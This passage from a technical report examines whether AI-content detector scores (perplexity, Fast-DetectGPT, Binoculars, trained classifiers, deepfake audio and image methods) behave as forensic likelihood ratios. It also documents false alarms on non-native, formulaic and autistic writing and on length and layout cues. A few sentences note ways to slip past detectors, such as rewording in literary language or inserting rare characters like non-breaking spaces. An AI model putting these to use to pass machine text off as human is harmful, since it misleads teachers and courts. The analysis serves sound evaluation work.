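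*A Quantitative Comparison of the Performance of Likelihood Ratio Systems* (Versteegh, 2024), a Delft master's thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, is more favourable to percentile ranks, finding that they can improve a common-source similarity score when the samples are large. This is compatible with Morrison's objection, because Versteegh compared systems by their Cllr, which averages a penalty over many comparisons, while Morrison's objection concerns the LR for a particular pair. Ranks can lower the average penalty and still give a typical source too high an LR. Versteegh's simulations also partly support Morrison's recommendation, because the common-source method that works directly from the measurements did best, provided that there were not too many properties and that all sources were equally variable.

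### Are similarity-only LRs wrong, or just less informed?

An LR from a similarity-only score compares the probability of that degree of similarity between two items from one random source with its probability between items from two random sources. Morrison and Enzinger object that an expert calculates similarity from measurements already in hand and discards some of the information in them. They therefore reject an analogy with an object's length and width, which could be used to defend such scores as simply different evidence. Length and width give different LRs and neither is wrong, but they are separate measurements.

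Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, go much further and conclude that score-based LRs have no place in Bayesian reasoning about evidence. They accept that scores may be useful for making decisions with known error rates. They object that the common-source similarity score reflects only how rare the level of similarity is. For example, a score that records only "same blood type" gives a match on AB negative, which fewer than 1% of people have, the same weight as a match on O positive, which about 40% have.

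They ran simulations like Morrison and Enzinger's, with one typical and one rare known source, and found that the score-based likelihood ratios strongly tended to be too high. They warn that this could seriously harm innocent suspects.

Neumann and Ausdemore also reject anchoring the score on the suspect. Suppose the question is whether a trace came from A or from B. An expert who measures the trace's similarity to A's sample may get an LR that favours B, while an expert who measures its similarity to B's sample may get one that favours A. They call this incoherent because the side the evidence supports can depend on which suspect the expert starts with. They also reject the mixed anchoring that Morrison and Enzinger tested, because its numerator and denominator refer to different evidence. They did not examine scores that divide by a population model, so their results don't count directly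 against the score of this kind that Morrison and Enzinger recommend.

Vergeer defends even similarity-only scores. He proves that updating the prior odds with a well-calibrated LR system's output is on average at least as good as leaving them alone, under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. This holds whether or not the score includes typicality. He also proves that a score can never do better on average than the measurements it came from. A court without a usable model of the measurements would therefore do better, over many cases, with the similarity score than with nothing.

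Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, prove a more general version: however serious each kind of mistake is, using more information lowers the expected loss from the best decision or leaves it unchanged. In their view, all LRs are of one kind and differ only in how much of the available information they use. They illustrate this with DNA tests of whether two people are siblings. The LR can be based on the number of DNA variants the two share, on their full profiles, or on those profiles plus the profiles of one person's parents. Each step changes the LR, sometimes drastically, but each earlier LR was correct for the information it used. They add that a better test could reveal information missing from measurements now considered "full".

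Boonstra and colleagues reply to the charge of incoherence that an expert who starts with A's sample and one who starts with B's get different likelihood ratios because they have used different information. Once both samples are in the calculation, the order makes no difference. This answers the logical complaint, but it doesn't help a court whose expert ran only one of the two comparisons. They also say that an expert may not calculate several likelihood ratios and report the most striking one.

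They also object that Neumann and Ausdemore fixed the known sources in advance, one of them about three standard deviations from the population mean, when a fair test would draw sources at random. This is a good objection to any general claim about how often score-based LRs go wrong. But a defendant is a particular source, and a court cannot tell from an average over random sources whether the LR is too high for that defendant.

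Vergeer agrees that similarity scores can produce higher LRs against innocent suspects whose characteristics are common, and calls this an unwanted bias. But he argues that every practical system has such biases, because someone has to choose which properties to measure and which curves to fit. With a similarity score, the expert can at least see that the suspect is a common type and adjust the LR, though usually only by judgement.

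### A calibrated LR is an average

Both sides are describing the same piece of arithmetic. Write e for the full measurements of a pair of items and s for the score calculated from them. Many different values of e lead to the same s. The probability of the score is the sum of the probabilities of all those values:

P(s | same source) = sum of P(e | same source)

By the definition of the LR, P(e | same source) equals LR(e) × P(e | different sources). Substituting this gives

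P(s | same source) = sum of LR(e) × P(e | different sources)

Dividing both sides by P(s | different sources) turns the left side into the LR of the score. On the right, each LR(e) now has a weight, which is the share of different-source pairs with score s that have those measurements. So:

**LR(s) = the average of LR(e) among different-source pairs with score s**

(The derivation assumes that any measurements the same source could produce are at least possible for different sources.)

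Boonstra and colleagues' rule for adding information leads to the same result. They multiply the score's LR by a second LR, for whatever the measurements add, to get the full LR. Correct LRs average 1 when the rival proposition is true, so among different-source pairs with a given score, the second LR averages 1 and the full LR averages the score's LR.

Such an average can combine very different values, as an example with fibres shows. Suppose one garment in five sheds the same common type of fibre, and the rest are divided equally among 4,000 rare types, each found in one garment in 5,000. The score records only whether the types match. Two garments from the same source always match, and two random garments match about 4% of the time, so a match has an LR of about 25.

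That figure is perfectly calibrated, but it isn't the correct LR for any fibre. The LR is 5 for a match on the common type and 5,000 for a match on a rare type. Among coincidental matches, about 996 in 1,000 involve the common type, and the remaining 4 raise the average from 5 to 25. An LR of 25 is therefore five times too high for nearly every innocent suspect whose garment happens to match.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in Morrison and Enzinger's population. Among perfect matches between different sources, the correct LRs start at 2.2 and average exactly 3, the LR that the difference score gives, but about three quarters of them are below 3. Coincidental matches happen mostly where sources are crowded together, and matches there should have the lowest LRs.

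The fibre example also shows why a test of the whole system can miss the problem. Across the mixed collection, an LR of 25 occurs 25 times as often in same-source pairs as in different-source pairs, as calibration requires. This is called pooled calibration, and it guarantees only that the LRs are right on average. The error appears when the expert tests the common type separately and finds that a match has an LR of only 5. Calibration on material that shares a stated property with the questioned item, here the type of fibre, is called conditional calibration.

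Boonstra and colleagues point out that if the two items have the same source, the chance that the full measurements would reduce the score's LR to a tenth or less is at most 1 in 10. There is no such limit when the sources are different, as they are when a suspect is innocent. Almost all the individual LRs can then be too high while the average stays correct, provided that a few are much too low.

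Boonstra and colleagues also describe a case in which the expert should distrust a calculated LR. In a population with a mean of 10, two measurements of 5 have a common-source LR of about 5.6. If the expert also knows that the known source has an average of 0, the LR falls to 0.013, because such a source would hardly ever produce a 5. An expert who knows this average but has no model for it can still see that 5.6 is probably too high, and they advise care before reporting it. The same caution applies to an expert who can see that a fibre is of the common type, because the LR of 25 is valid for someone who knows only that the fibres match.

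The derivation also applies when a detector scores a single item instead of comparing two. If "synthetic" replaces "same source" and "authentic" replaces "different sources", the LR of a detector score is the average of the feature-based LRs of all authentic items with that score, whatever mixture of writers, cameras or microphones produced them.

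## Do AI-detector scores already take account of typicality?

Some AI detectors take account of typicality, but they usually measure it against whatever authentic items their developers collected. Others compare an item only with what a machine would produce. The answer also depends on what the court wants to know, because forensic scientists developed the typicality correction for a question that most detectors don't address.

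### Three questions about origin

The forensic correction applies when two items may share a source, such as a fibre and a jumper. The same question arises with digital media. In *Source-anchored, trace-anchored, and general match score-based likelihood ratios*, Reinders, Ommen and Newman (2022) consider an investigator who wants to know whether a suspect's camera took a particular image. The source can also be a generator. *Robust Deepfake Speech Algorithm Recognition* (2025) adapts speaker-recognition methods to identify the algorithm that generated a recording instead of the person speaking. Similarity and typicality keep their usual meanings here. Two synthetic recordings may be alike because one program made both, or because many programs leave the same traces.

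Most detectors assess whether a single item belongs to the class "synthetic". A teacher with a suspicious essay, for example, has no specific source to compare it with. Similarity is then how well the essay matches generator output, and typicality is how common such essays are among authentic ones.

In other cases, a recording sounds like the defendant, who says that somebody cloned the voice. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes, in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, treat this as a separate question from ordinary voice comparison. Bartle, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, likewise distinguish clones of a real person from synthetic speech that imitates nobody in particular. A good clone resembles its target, so a close match with the defendant's voice is probable whether the recording is genuine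 or cloned, and does little to distinguish the two. Similarity now means how well the recording fits the output of a program that cloned the defendant. Typicality means how common the recording's properties are in the defendant's own genuine speech, and how common they are among other people matters little.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, built a system for this last question. They cloned six speakers with two commercial programs. For each speaker, they fitted one statistical model to genuine speech and another to the clones, then divided the probability density of each questioned vowel under the genuine model by its density under the clone model. They deliberately left out the model of other speakers that voice comparison relies on. The most useful vowel, the one in "book", gave Cllr values between 0.21 and 0.44. Measures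 that summarise the whole recording did much worse, although some are good at telling speakers apart. We would expect this if cloning programs copy those overall characteristics well.

Choosing the right genuine speech is hard, as a control test in the same study shows. Yang and colleagues took two sets of genuine recordings of one person, usually made more than three years apart, and used the same method to tell them apart. For the four speakers whose recordings came from YouTube interviews, the vowel in "book" gave Cllr values between 0.51 and 0.71, so the method can partly distinguish a person from the same person a few years earlier. If an expert fits the genuine model to a single session, a genuine recording from another year may look untypical of that speaker. Yang and colleagues say their method is not a full LR system for court use.

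### Trained two-class classifiers

Many detectors are neural networks that developers train on items labelled "synthetic" or "authentic". The network outputs a number called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. If q is the probability of "synthetic", then

logit = ln[q ÷ (1 − q)]

In the usual training procedure, the penalty is −ln q for each synthetic item and −ln(1 − q) for each authentic one, where q is the network's estimated probability that the item is synthetic. Suppose that, among training items with measured properties x, the number of synthetic items is a and the number of authentic items is b. Their total penalty is −a ln q − b ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = a/(a + b). The ideal logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), is therefore ln(a/b).

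The number a equals the number of synthetic training items multiplied by the probability of x among them, and b is the corresponding product for authentic items. So:

**ideal logit = ln[p(x | synthetic) ÷ p(x | authentic)] + ln[number of synthetic training items ÷ number of authentic training items]**

The ratio of the two probabilities is a feature-based LR. Its denominator is the typicality that forensic scientists ask for, so a property that is equally common in both classes doesn't affect the score. The rest of the formula is the prior, which is included in a score such as "97% AI". An expert who knows the proportions of AI and human text in the training data can subtract it.

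But this typicality is relative to the authentic items in the training set. Suppose developers train a text detector on 100,000 synthetic and 100,000 authentic texts. Cover letters are easy to generate, so they make up 20,000 of the synthetic texts but 2,000 of the authentic ones. The questioned item is a cover letter that a language model is three times as likely to produce as a human applicant is. Because cover letters are 10 times as common among the synthetic texts, an ideal network would calculate that the letter is 10 × 3 = 30 times as probable among the synthetic texts as among the authentic ones, and the detector would display 97%.

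Everyone in the case agrees that the item is a cover letter, so the correct LR is 3. Subtracting the hidden prior doesn't help, because the two classes are the same size overall. The tenfold error comes from the shortage of authentic cover letters, which raises every cover letter's logit by ln 10. An expert could therefore remove the error by recalibrating this ideal detector on cover letters alone.

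Phonexia's *Deepfake detection*, the documentation for a commercial voice detector, attributes the detector's lower false-alarm rate on telephone recordings to the telephone speech in its training data. We would expect this if the training set determines what counts as typical. The documentation defines the score as a log-likelihood ratio but explains it as how much more likely the input is to be a deepfake than genuine, which describes posterior odds.

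Training on matched pairs can prevent the imbalance. Negroni and colleagues trained each of their five speech models on genuine recordings and on copies of them with one artificial flaw added, so every speaker, sentence and microphone appears equally often in both classes. But the "synthetic" class then consists of doctored genuine recordings, which may differ from what a real speech generator produces.

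Real networks have too little data to learn the probability of every combination of properties, and they often become overconfident, so their logits still need converting to LRs. A developer's own calibration may not be enough, because it often has a different target. For example, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) adjusts a detector so that 90% of the items scoring 0.9 are fake, which makes the score a posterior probability rather than an LR.

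Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* that two-class text detectors have a more basic flaw, in that they treat "human" as a single author with a single style. A classifier trained to separate one human writer, A, from a language model has to assign a text by another human, B, to one of the two, and it may assign it to the model. Adding B's texts to the training set corrects that error, but the same problem arises with the next writer, and nobody can collect a representative sample of all human writing. Bevendorff and colleagues accept that two-class detectors have worked well so far, because machine text is often far from typical human text, but they expect detection to become harder as language models improve.

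They would prefer to treat detection as authorship verification, which compares a questioned text only with samples from one known author, here the language model. This may produce a more robust detector, but it discards the denominator of the LR, which a court still needs. The court doesn't need a sample of all human writing if the rival proposition is that one of the students on a particular course wrote the essay.

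### One-sided scores

Some detectors don't use a human class at all. They measure how well an item fits a generator and treat a good fit as a sign of synthetic origin. The basic example for text is the mean log-likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the score is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

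mean log-likelihood = (1/N) × sum of ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus this average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally probable tokens. Detectors that use perplexity treat a low value as a sign that a machine wrote the text. The idea, according to *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), is that the higher a text's average log-probability, the more likely it is that the model wrote it.

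A small example shows why this goes wrong for formulaic writing. Suppose a job applicant writes a 100-word letter in which each word is one token. At every position, the model gives a 90% probability to the conventional word and 10% to one alternative. The applicant uses the conventional word 90 times and the alternative 10 times. The mean log-likelihood is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, which gives a perplexity of 1.4.

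The model then writes a 100-word story. Stories are less predictable, so at each position it gives a probability of 30% to the most probable word and 5% to each of 14 others. It uses the most probable word 30 times, which is the expected number. The story's perplexity is about 12. A detector that relies on perplexity therefore rates the applicant's letter as far more machine-like than the story, even though the model wrote the story.

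The LR for the letter depends on how other applicants write, which does not enter the score. If they also use the conventional word 90% of the time, choosing each word independently, the letter is equally probable under both propositions and the LR is 1. If they use it only 75% of the time, the LR is

(0.1 ÷ 0.25)¹⁰ × (0.9 ÷ 0.75)⁹⁰ ≈ 1,400

The perplexity is 1.4 in both cases.

The direction of the evidence can even change with the kind of text. Su and colleagues tested a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They expected machine text to have higher entropy. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The same seven language models wrote the machine texts in all three tests, and the average AUROC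 across them was 57% for news, 59% for Wikipedia paragraphs and 39% for stories. Human stories therefore usually had higher entropy than machine stories.

Bevendorff and colleagues found a similar dependence in human writing, where student essays had a much smaller variety of three-character sequences than news articles. Most language models also produced less variety than humans, so a threshold suited to journalists' writing could wrongly flag students' essays as machine-written. Most models also had a less varied vocabulary than human writers, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 had a more varied one. A rule that treats a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine origin would therefore count those three models' vocabulary as evidence of human authorship.

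Reconstruction error plays the same role for images. Many image generators can compress a picture into a compact code and rebuild the picture from it. A detector puts the questioned image through this process and measures how much it changes. Images from that generator tend to change little, but a genuine photograph of a clear sky may also change little because it contains little detail. *PRADA* (2026), an attribution method, calculates an error of this kind for one family of image generators. It attributes an image to the generator with the highest positive score. If every score is negative, no known generator fits, and the method classifies the image as real or from an unknown model without measuring how well it fits authentic photographs.

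### Normalised scores

Some texts are easy to predict whoever writes them, and several detectors correct for this. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* that these detectors, like simpler ones, score individual tokens and then combine the results. They differ from the simpler detectors in what they compare the text with.

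DetectGPT makes slightly reworded copies of the text and compares its log-probability with theirs:

DetectGPT = [ln p(text) − average ln p(copies)] ÷ standard deviation of ln p(copies)

The idea is that a language model's output lies near a local peak in the probability the model assigns to text, so rewording the output usually lowers that probability more than rewording human text does.

Fast-DetectGPT replaces the copies with the model's own predictions. At each position, it keeps the preceding text and considers which tokens the model might have produced there:

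Fast-DetectGPT = [ln p(text) − expected ln p] ÷ standard deviation of ln p

The log-likelihood/log-rank ratio (LRR), which Su and colleagues introduced, also uses each token's rank in the model's list of predictions, where 1 is the most probable:

LRR = −(sum of ln p(token)) ÷ (sum of ln rank(token))

Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by a quantity called log cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly one model predicts the tokens that the other considers probable at the same positions:

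Binoculars = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

The table shows three of these scores for the letter, the machine-written story, and a story by a human novelist who uses the most probable word only 15 times in 100. The scores are calculated assuming that the detector uses the model that wrote the machine story, that the two Binoculars models make identical predictions, and that the less probable words in the stories are spread evenly over their ranks.

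| Text | Perplexity | LRR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's letter | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Machine-written story | 12 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Novelist's story | 15 | 1.6 | −3.3 | 1.11 |
| Values that suggest a machine | Low | High | High | Low |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for the difference in predictability between letters and stories. With either method, the machine-written story looks at least as machine-like as the letter and is clearly separate from the novelist's story. LRR doesn't achieve this here, because the letter contains so many top-ranked words that the denominator is very small, which gives the letter by far the highest score of the three texts.

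The applicant's letter still gets the same Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scores as the machine's own work. In a text like this, the model's predictions imply 10 unconventional words in 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The Fast-DetectGPT score is therefore (10 − number of unconventional words) ÷ 3, which is 0 for the applicant. This formula doesn't include the number of unconventional words that other applicants use, so, as before, the correct LR may be 1 or 1,400.

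These scores do contain a kind of typicality, namely how typical the text is of what a language model would write in the same context. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes Binoculars as computing a "cross-model likelihood ratio". This differs from a forensic LR because neither of the two models represents the human writers in the case.

None of the four scores compares a text's probability under the generator with its probability under a model of the relevant human population. DetectGPT compares the text with reworded copies, LRR with its ranks, and the other two with what a model predicts on average. Language models learn from human writing, so their predictions partly reflect what is common among humans. A model trained only on texts from the relevant population could supply the missing denominator, much as a population model does in voice comparison. The expert would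 divide the probability of the questioned text under the generator by its probability under this human model.

Normalisation often helps in tests, but not always. Su and colleagues found that replacing log-likelihood with LRR raised the AUROC, averaged over seven language models, from 81% to 86% for news, from 76% to 89% for Wikipedia paragraphs and from 93% to 96% for stories. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 5,000 human-written Chinese texts and on continuations that six newer models wrote from the first 30 tokens of each. Binoculars reached 87%, but LRR (71%) and Fast-DetectGPT (73%) did slightly worse than plain log-likelihood (74%). Even a high AUROC shows only that a score ranks most texts correctly, not whether formulaic human writers get LRs that are too high.

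La Cava and Tagarelli take account of human texts after calculating the scores. Their detector measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences, then calculates five numbers from the two perplexities, such as their difference and their ratio. For each kind of text, such as news or reviews, they fit one curve to each number's values for human texts and another to its values for machine texts. Dividing the height of the machine curve by that of the human curve gives a score-based LR, but the detector uses it only to cast a vote for "human" or "machine". The five numbers all come from the same two perplexities, so multiplying the five LRs would count much of the evidence several times. Voting avoids this, but it discards the strength of the evidence.

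This method measures typicality from the human curve, so it is relative to human texts of the same kind. The detector can also give no verdict if a value is very improbable on both curves, which is a useful safeguard because the ratio of two tiny heights is unreliable.

### Pair scores

Some detectors compare the questioned item with authentic reference material, which makes them look more like traditional forensic methods. *Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence*, a 2026 preprint, is a rare attempt to calculate forensic LRs for deepfakes this way. It paired real images with other real images and with fake ones, used a neural network to describe each image with 2,048 numbers, and calculated a similarity score for each pair. It then fitted a kernel density to the scores for each kind of pair. The LR is the ratio of the two densities.

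The pair score tests the class question, whether the questioned image is real or fake, given that the reference image is real. It does not test whether the two images share a source, since two real images can show different people and come from different cameras.

The calculation used the average description of the real images as its reference, so the score measures how close the questioned image is to an average real one. This counts against authentic images that are unusual, for example because of odd lighting or heavy compression, whereas perplexity counts against authentic texts that are too ordinary. The curve for real pairs partly corrects for this, because it shows how far real images in the collection usually lie from their average, but it doesn't cover kinds of image that are missing from the collection.

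The narrow collection consisted of frames from 49 real videos and 49 fake ones. All the fakes showed the face of the actor Nicolas Cage, so the score may respond partly to his face. The authors also seem to have split individual frames, rather than whole videos, between the training and test sets. If so, the network may have been trained on frames nearly identical to those in the test set.

On the test set, the equal error rate was 0.0192, or three errors in the 156 test pairs of each kind. The Cllr was 0.0202, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) lowered it to 0.0128. If the authors fitted PAV to separate pairs, 0.0128 measures how well the recalibrated system works on new images. If they fitted it to the test pairs, 0.0128 is Cllr-min, which measures only how well the system ranks those pairs.

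The conversion seems to have been fitted to the test pairs, because 0.0128 is 2/156. PAV produces this value if it gives an LR of 1 to two test pairs of each kind, with a penalty of 1 each, and infinite LRs in the correct direction to the other 308, with no penalty. A conversion fitted to separate data would be less likely to produce such a simple fraction. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the equal error rate doesn't quite fit it, because with three errors of each kind, no order-preserving conversion can bring the Cllr below 3/156, or 0.0192. The kernel densities may have changed the ranking, or the two figures may have been calculated in slightly different ways. The earlier Cllr of 0.0202 is safer to quote, though it too describes performance on this one small collection.

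Pair scores can also help decide whether a recording is a clone of a known speaker. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a method that builds a profile of the speaker from reference recordings, one speech sound at a time, and compares each sound in the questioned recording with that profile. A poor match supports "clone" only if it is more common among clones than among the speaker's other genuine recordings. To establish this, the expert also needs scores from clones and from genuine recordings made on other occasions, since Yang and colleagues found that the same person can sound measurably different a few years later.

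### Typicality in each type of score

The table describes each score before an expert recalibrates it for a case, except where the method itself includes fitted curves.

| Type of score | Typicality it contains | Relative to which population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained two-class classifier | How common the item's properties are among authentic items, if training comes close to the ideal | The authentic items in the training set |
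| One-sided score: log-likelihood, perplexity, image reconstruction error | None | None |
| Normalised score: DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, LRR, Binoculars | How the text compares with reworded copies or with a model's predictions | Texts that a language model might have produced; no human writers |
| Perplexity changes with separate human and machine curves (La Cava and Tagarelli) | How common the values are among human texts | The human texts collected for that kind of writing |
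| Image pairs, real–real and real–fake | How far real images usually lie from the average real image | The real images in the collection |
| Comparison with a known speaker's profile | None, until the expert adds scores from other genuine recordings | None, until then |
| Separate genuine and clone models for one speaker (Yang and colleagues) | How common a vowel's properties are in the speaker's genuine speech | The genuine recordings used to fit the model |

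## What do detector scores respond to besides synthetic origin?

A detector's score can rise because a machine generated the item, but also because the item is short, plainly worded or laid out as a single paragraph. Detectors can therefore raise false alarms on authentic items that have these properties and miss synthetic items that lack them. Researchers can measure the false alarms by running detectors on items known to be authentic, such as texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

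### Predictable wording

The best-known evidence concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

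The LR of a flag is the share of synthetic texts flagged divided by the false-positive rate, so it can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. At these average false-positive rates, the maximum LR is 1/0.052 = 19 for the American essays and 1/0.612 = 1.6 for the TOEFL essays. If the detectors caught the same share of machine text in both settings, a teacher who applied the American LR to a TOEFL essay would overstate the evidence about twelvefold.

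The two groups of writers also differed in age and subject matter, so Liang and colleagues changed the wording of the essays and ran the detectors again. The average share flagged fell to 11.8% when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose to 56.7% when it simplified the American essays. ChatGPT chose some of the words in these rewritten essays, so a flag on one isn't simply a false positive, but the experiment does suggest that plain vocabulary was raising the scores. The same cue also causes detectors to miss synthetic text. When ChatGPT revised 31 college application essays it had written, using more literary language, the highest detection rate among the seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

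Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and newer ones do better. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested the commercial detector Plagramme on the same essays. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, whereas the best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so some other property of the TOEFL essays must explain why it flagged them more often.

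The pattern also depends on the language. Non-native writers of Czech produced less predictable text than native schoolchildren did, apparently because their spelling and grammar mistakes outweighed their limited vocabulary. In samples of 100 essays, Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native ones and 1% of the native ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Genre had a larger effect on predictability than native language did. Al Ali and colleagues measured log-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Human texts from a Czech corpus of mainly newspapers and magazines averaged 3.30 (standard deviation 0.27), while GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14 (standard deviation 0.29). Human thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, much closer to the machine texts than to the other human texts.

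Suppose an expert fits bell curves to the scores of the two sets of corpus texts and uses them to convert the score of an average human abstract, 2.34, into an LR. The LR in favour of "synthetic" comes to about 400. But human abstracts have their own curve, which peaks at 2.34 and has a standard deviation of 0.36. If the scores of machine-written abstracts vary as much as those of the GPT-4o texts, which have a standard deviation of 0.29, the LR at 2.34 cannot exceed 0.36/0.29, or about 1.2, wherever their average lies. An expert using the wrong human texts would therefore overstate the evidence more than 300-fold, even though the curves fit the corpus well.

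Detectors built or tested for one kind of writing can avoid much of this trouble. Schnell describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for postgraduate applicants. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin responded to the 2023 findings with its own test, which showed a significant disadvantage for non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

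The "AI" labels of two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, also have very low false-positive rates on college application essays, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). But GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold if a "Mixed" label also counts as a flag and low-confidence results are included. Applicants submit several essays each, so the chance that an applicant gets at least one false alarm is higher than the per-essay rate.

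### Editing and personal style

Comparing groups of writers doesn't show whether language, topic or something else caused a difference in scores. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead compared documents with edited versions of themselves. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three, supplied 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, each before and after a native speaker edited it. Each pair has the same author and content, so a change in score must come from the edits.

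The same edits to documents from 2018 to 2022 raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a trained two-class classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Another set of figures in the study gives somewhat different changes, but in the same directions for these two detectors. Heavier editing had a larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth.

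Editing can therefore raise or lower the rate of false alarms, depending on the detector. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes, so its overall influence was modest. Park and colleagues had no machine-written texts that had gone through the same editing, so we can't tell how editing changes the LR. If editing raised the flagged shares of human and machine texts by the same factor, the LR of a flag would stay the same.

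The largest differences in the study were between detectors. Four that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly every human document, while Binoculars flagged almost none. These extremes arose partly because the study rescaled all the scores and applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector. Binoculars' result is encouraging for human writers, but judging how strongly one of its flags points to synthetic origin also requires knowing what share of synthetic documents it flags.

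Detector scores also respond to AI editing of human text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that light AI edits to published abstracts led Pangram to flag 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. These flags are false alarms only if the proposition "synthetic" excludes human text edited by AI.

Autistic writers have reported frequent false accusations of using AI, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flagged posts from autism forums more often than others. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar first-person stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated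 the comparison on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, so length did not explain the gap.

For a given catch rate, raising the false positive rate from 1.2% to 1.7% lowers the LR of a flag by about 30%. This error is small compared with those above, and the evidence for it is weaker. Chambers and Kelley used the forum to infer who was autistic, and some posts from 2023 and 2024 may have been machine-generated. They also tested only one old detector. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it was about the same in both groups.

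### Length, layout and stray characters

Detector scores can respond to features that have little to do with how a person writes, such as the length of a passage. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) adapted mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, to detect AI-generated Kazakh text. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 7.6% of human passages as AI-generated. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, it flagged 24.4%.

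The likely reason is an unintended difference in length between the collected human and machine texts. Some 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human passages, so the detector could learn to treat shortness as a sign of machine origin. Adding texts from two Kazakh-built models, whose texts are even shorter, raised the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged to 82.2%.

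In other collections, machine texts are usually longer than human ones, as with the English answers to questions in *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026). Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length, so that detectors couldn't rely on length. Five adapted language models then reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on the collection they were trained on, but all did worse on a second collection. They may have learned other accidental cues, but the second collection also came from a different generator, which could explain the drop.

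Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on 30 countable properties of a text, which let them see what the detectors relied on. They used two public collections, PAN CLEF and COLING, and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught and has a maximum of 100. One detector trained on PAN CLEF scored 96.94 on new texts from that collection but 67.23 on COLING. The most important properties differed between the two collections, as we would expect if the detectors had partly learned how each collection was put together.

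For a detector trained on COLING, the most important property was the number of paragraphs. Human texts that it cleared had a median of 17 paragraphs, compared with 1 for those it flagged. The machine texts it missed had more paragraphs on average than those it caught. This cue therefore causes both false positives and false negatives. A web form that strips line breaks from an essay could change the detector's verdict.

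A detector can also have a respectable F1 when its flags are almost worthless as evidence. In that test, the detector caught 6,141 of 6,280 machine texts (98%) but wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones (74%). These counts give an F1 of about 81, but the LR of a flag is only 0.98/0.74, or 1.3.

Detector scores can also respond to invisible characters. Al Ali and colleagues trained a Czech detector that flagged 28.4% of essays by native schoolchildren and 47.6% of those by non-native writers, so it seemed to favour native writers. They then noticed that the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6% of the native essays, reversing the apparent bias. None of the training texts contained non-breaking spaces. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the detector had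 come to associate rare characters with human writing. If so, adding such characters to machine text might help it avoid detection.

### Language and script

Ozaman also tested five free detectors trained on English, because these are what a Kazakh school could download today. The table compares four of them with two detectors whose thresholds Ozaman set using Kazakh human writing. The fifth flagged nothing. The human passages all predate ChatGPT, and the catch rates are for the four generators that supplied mDeBERTa's training texts.

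| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged | LR of a flag |
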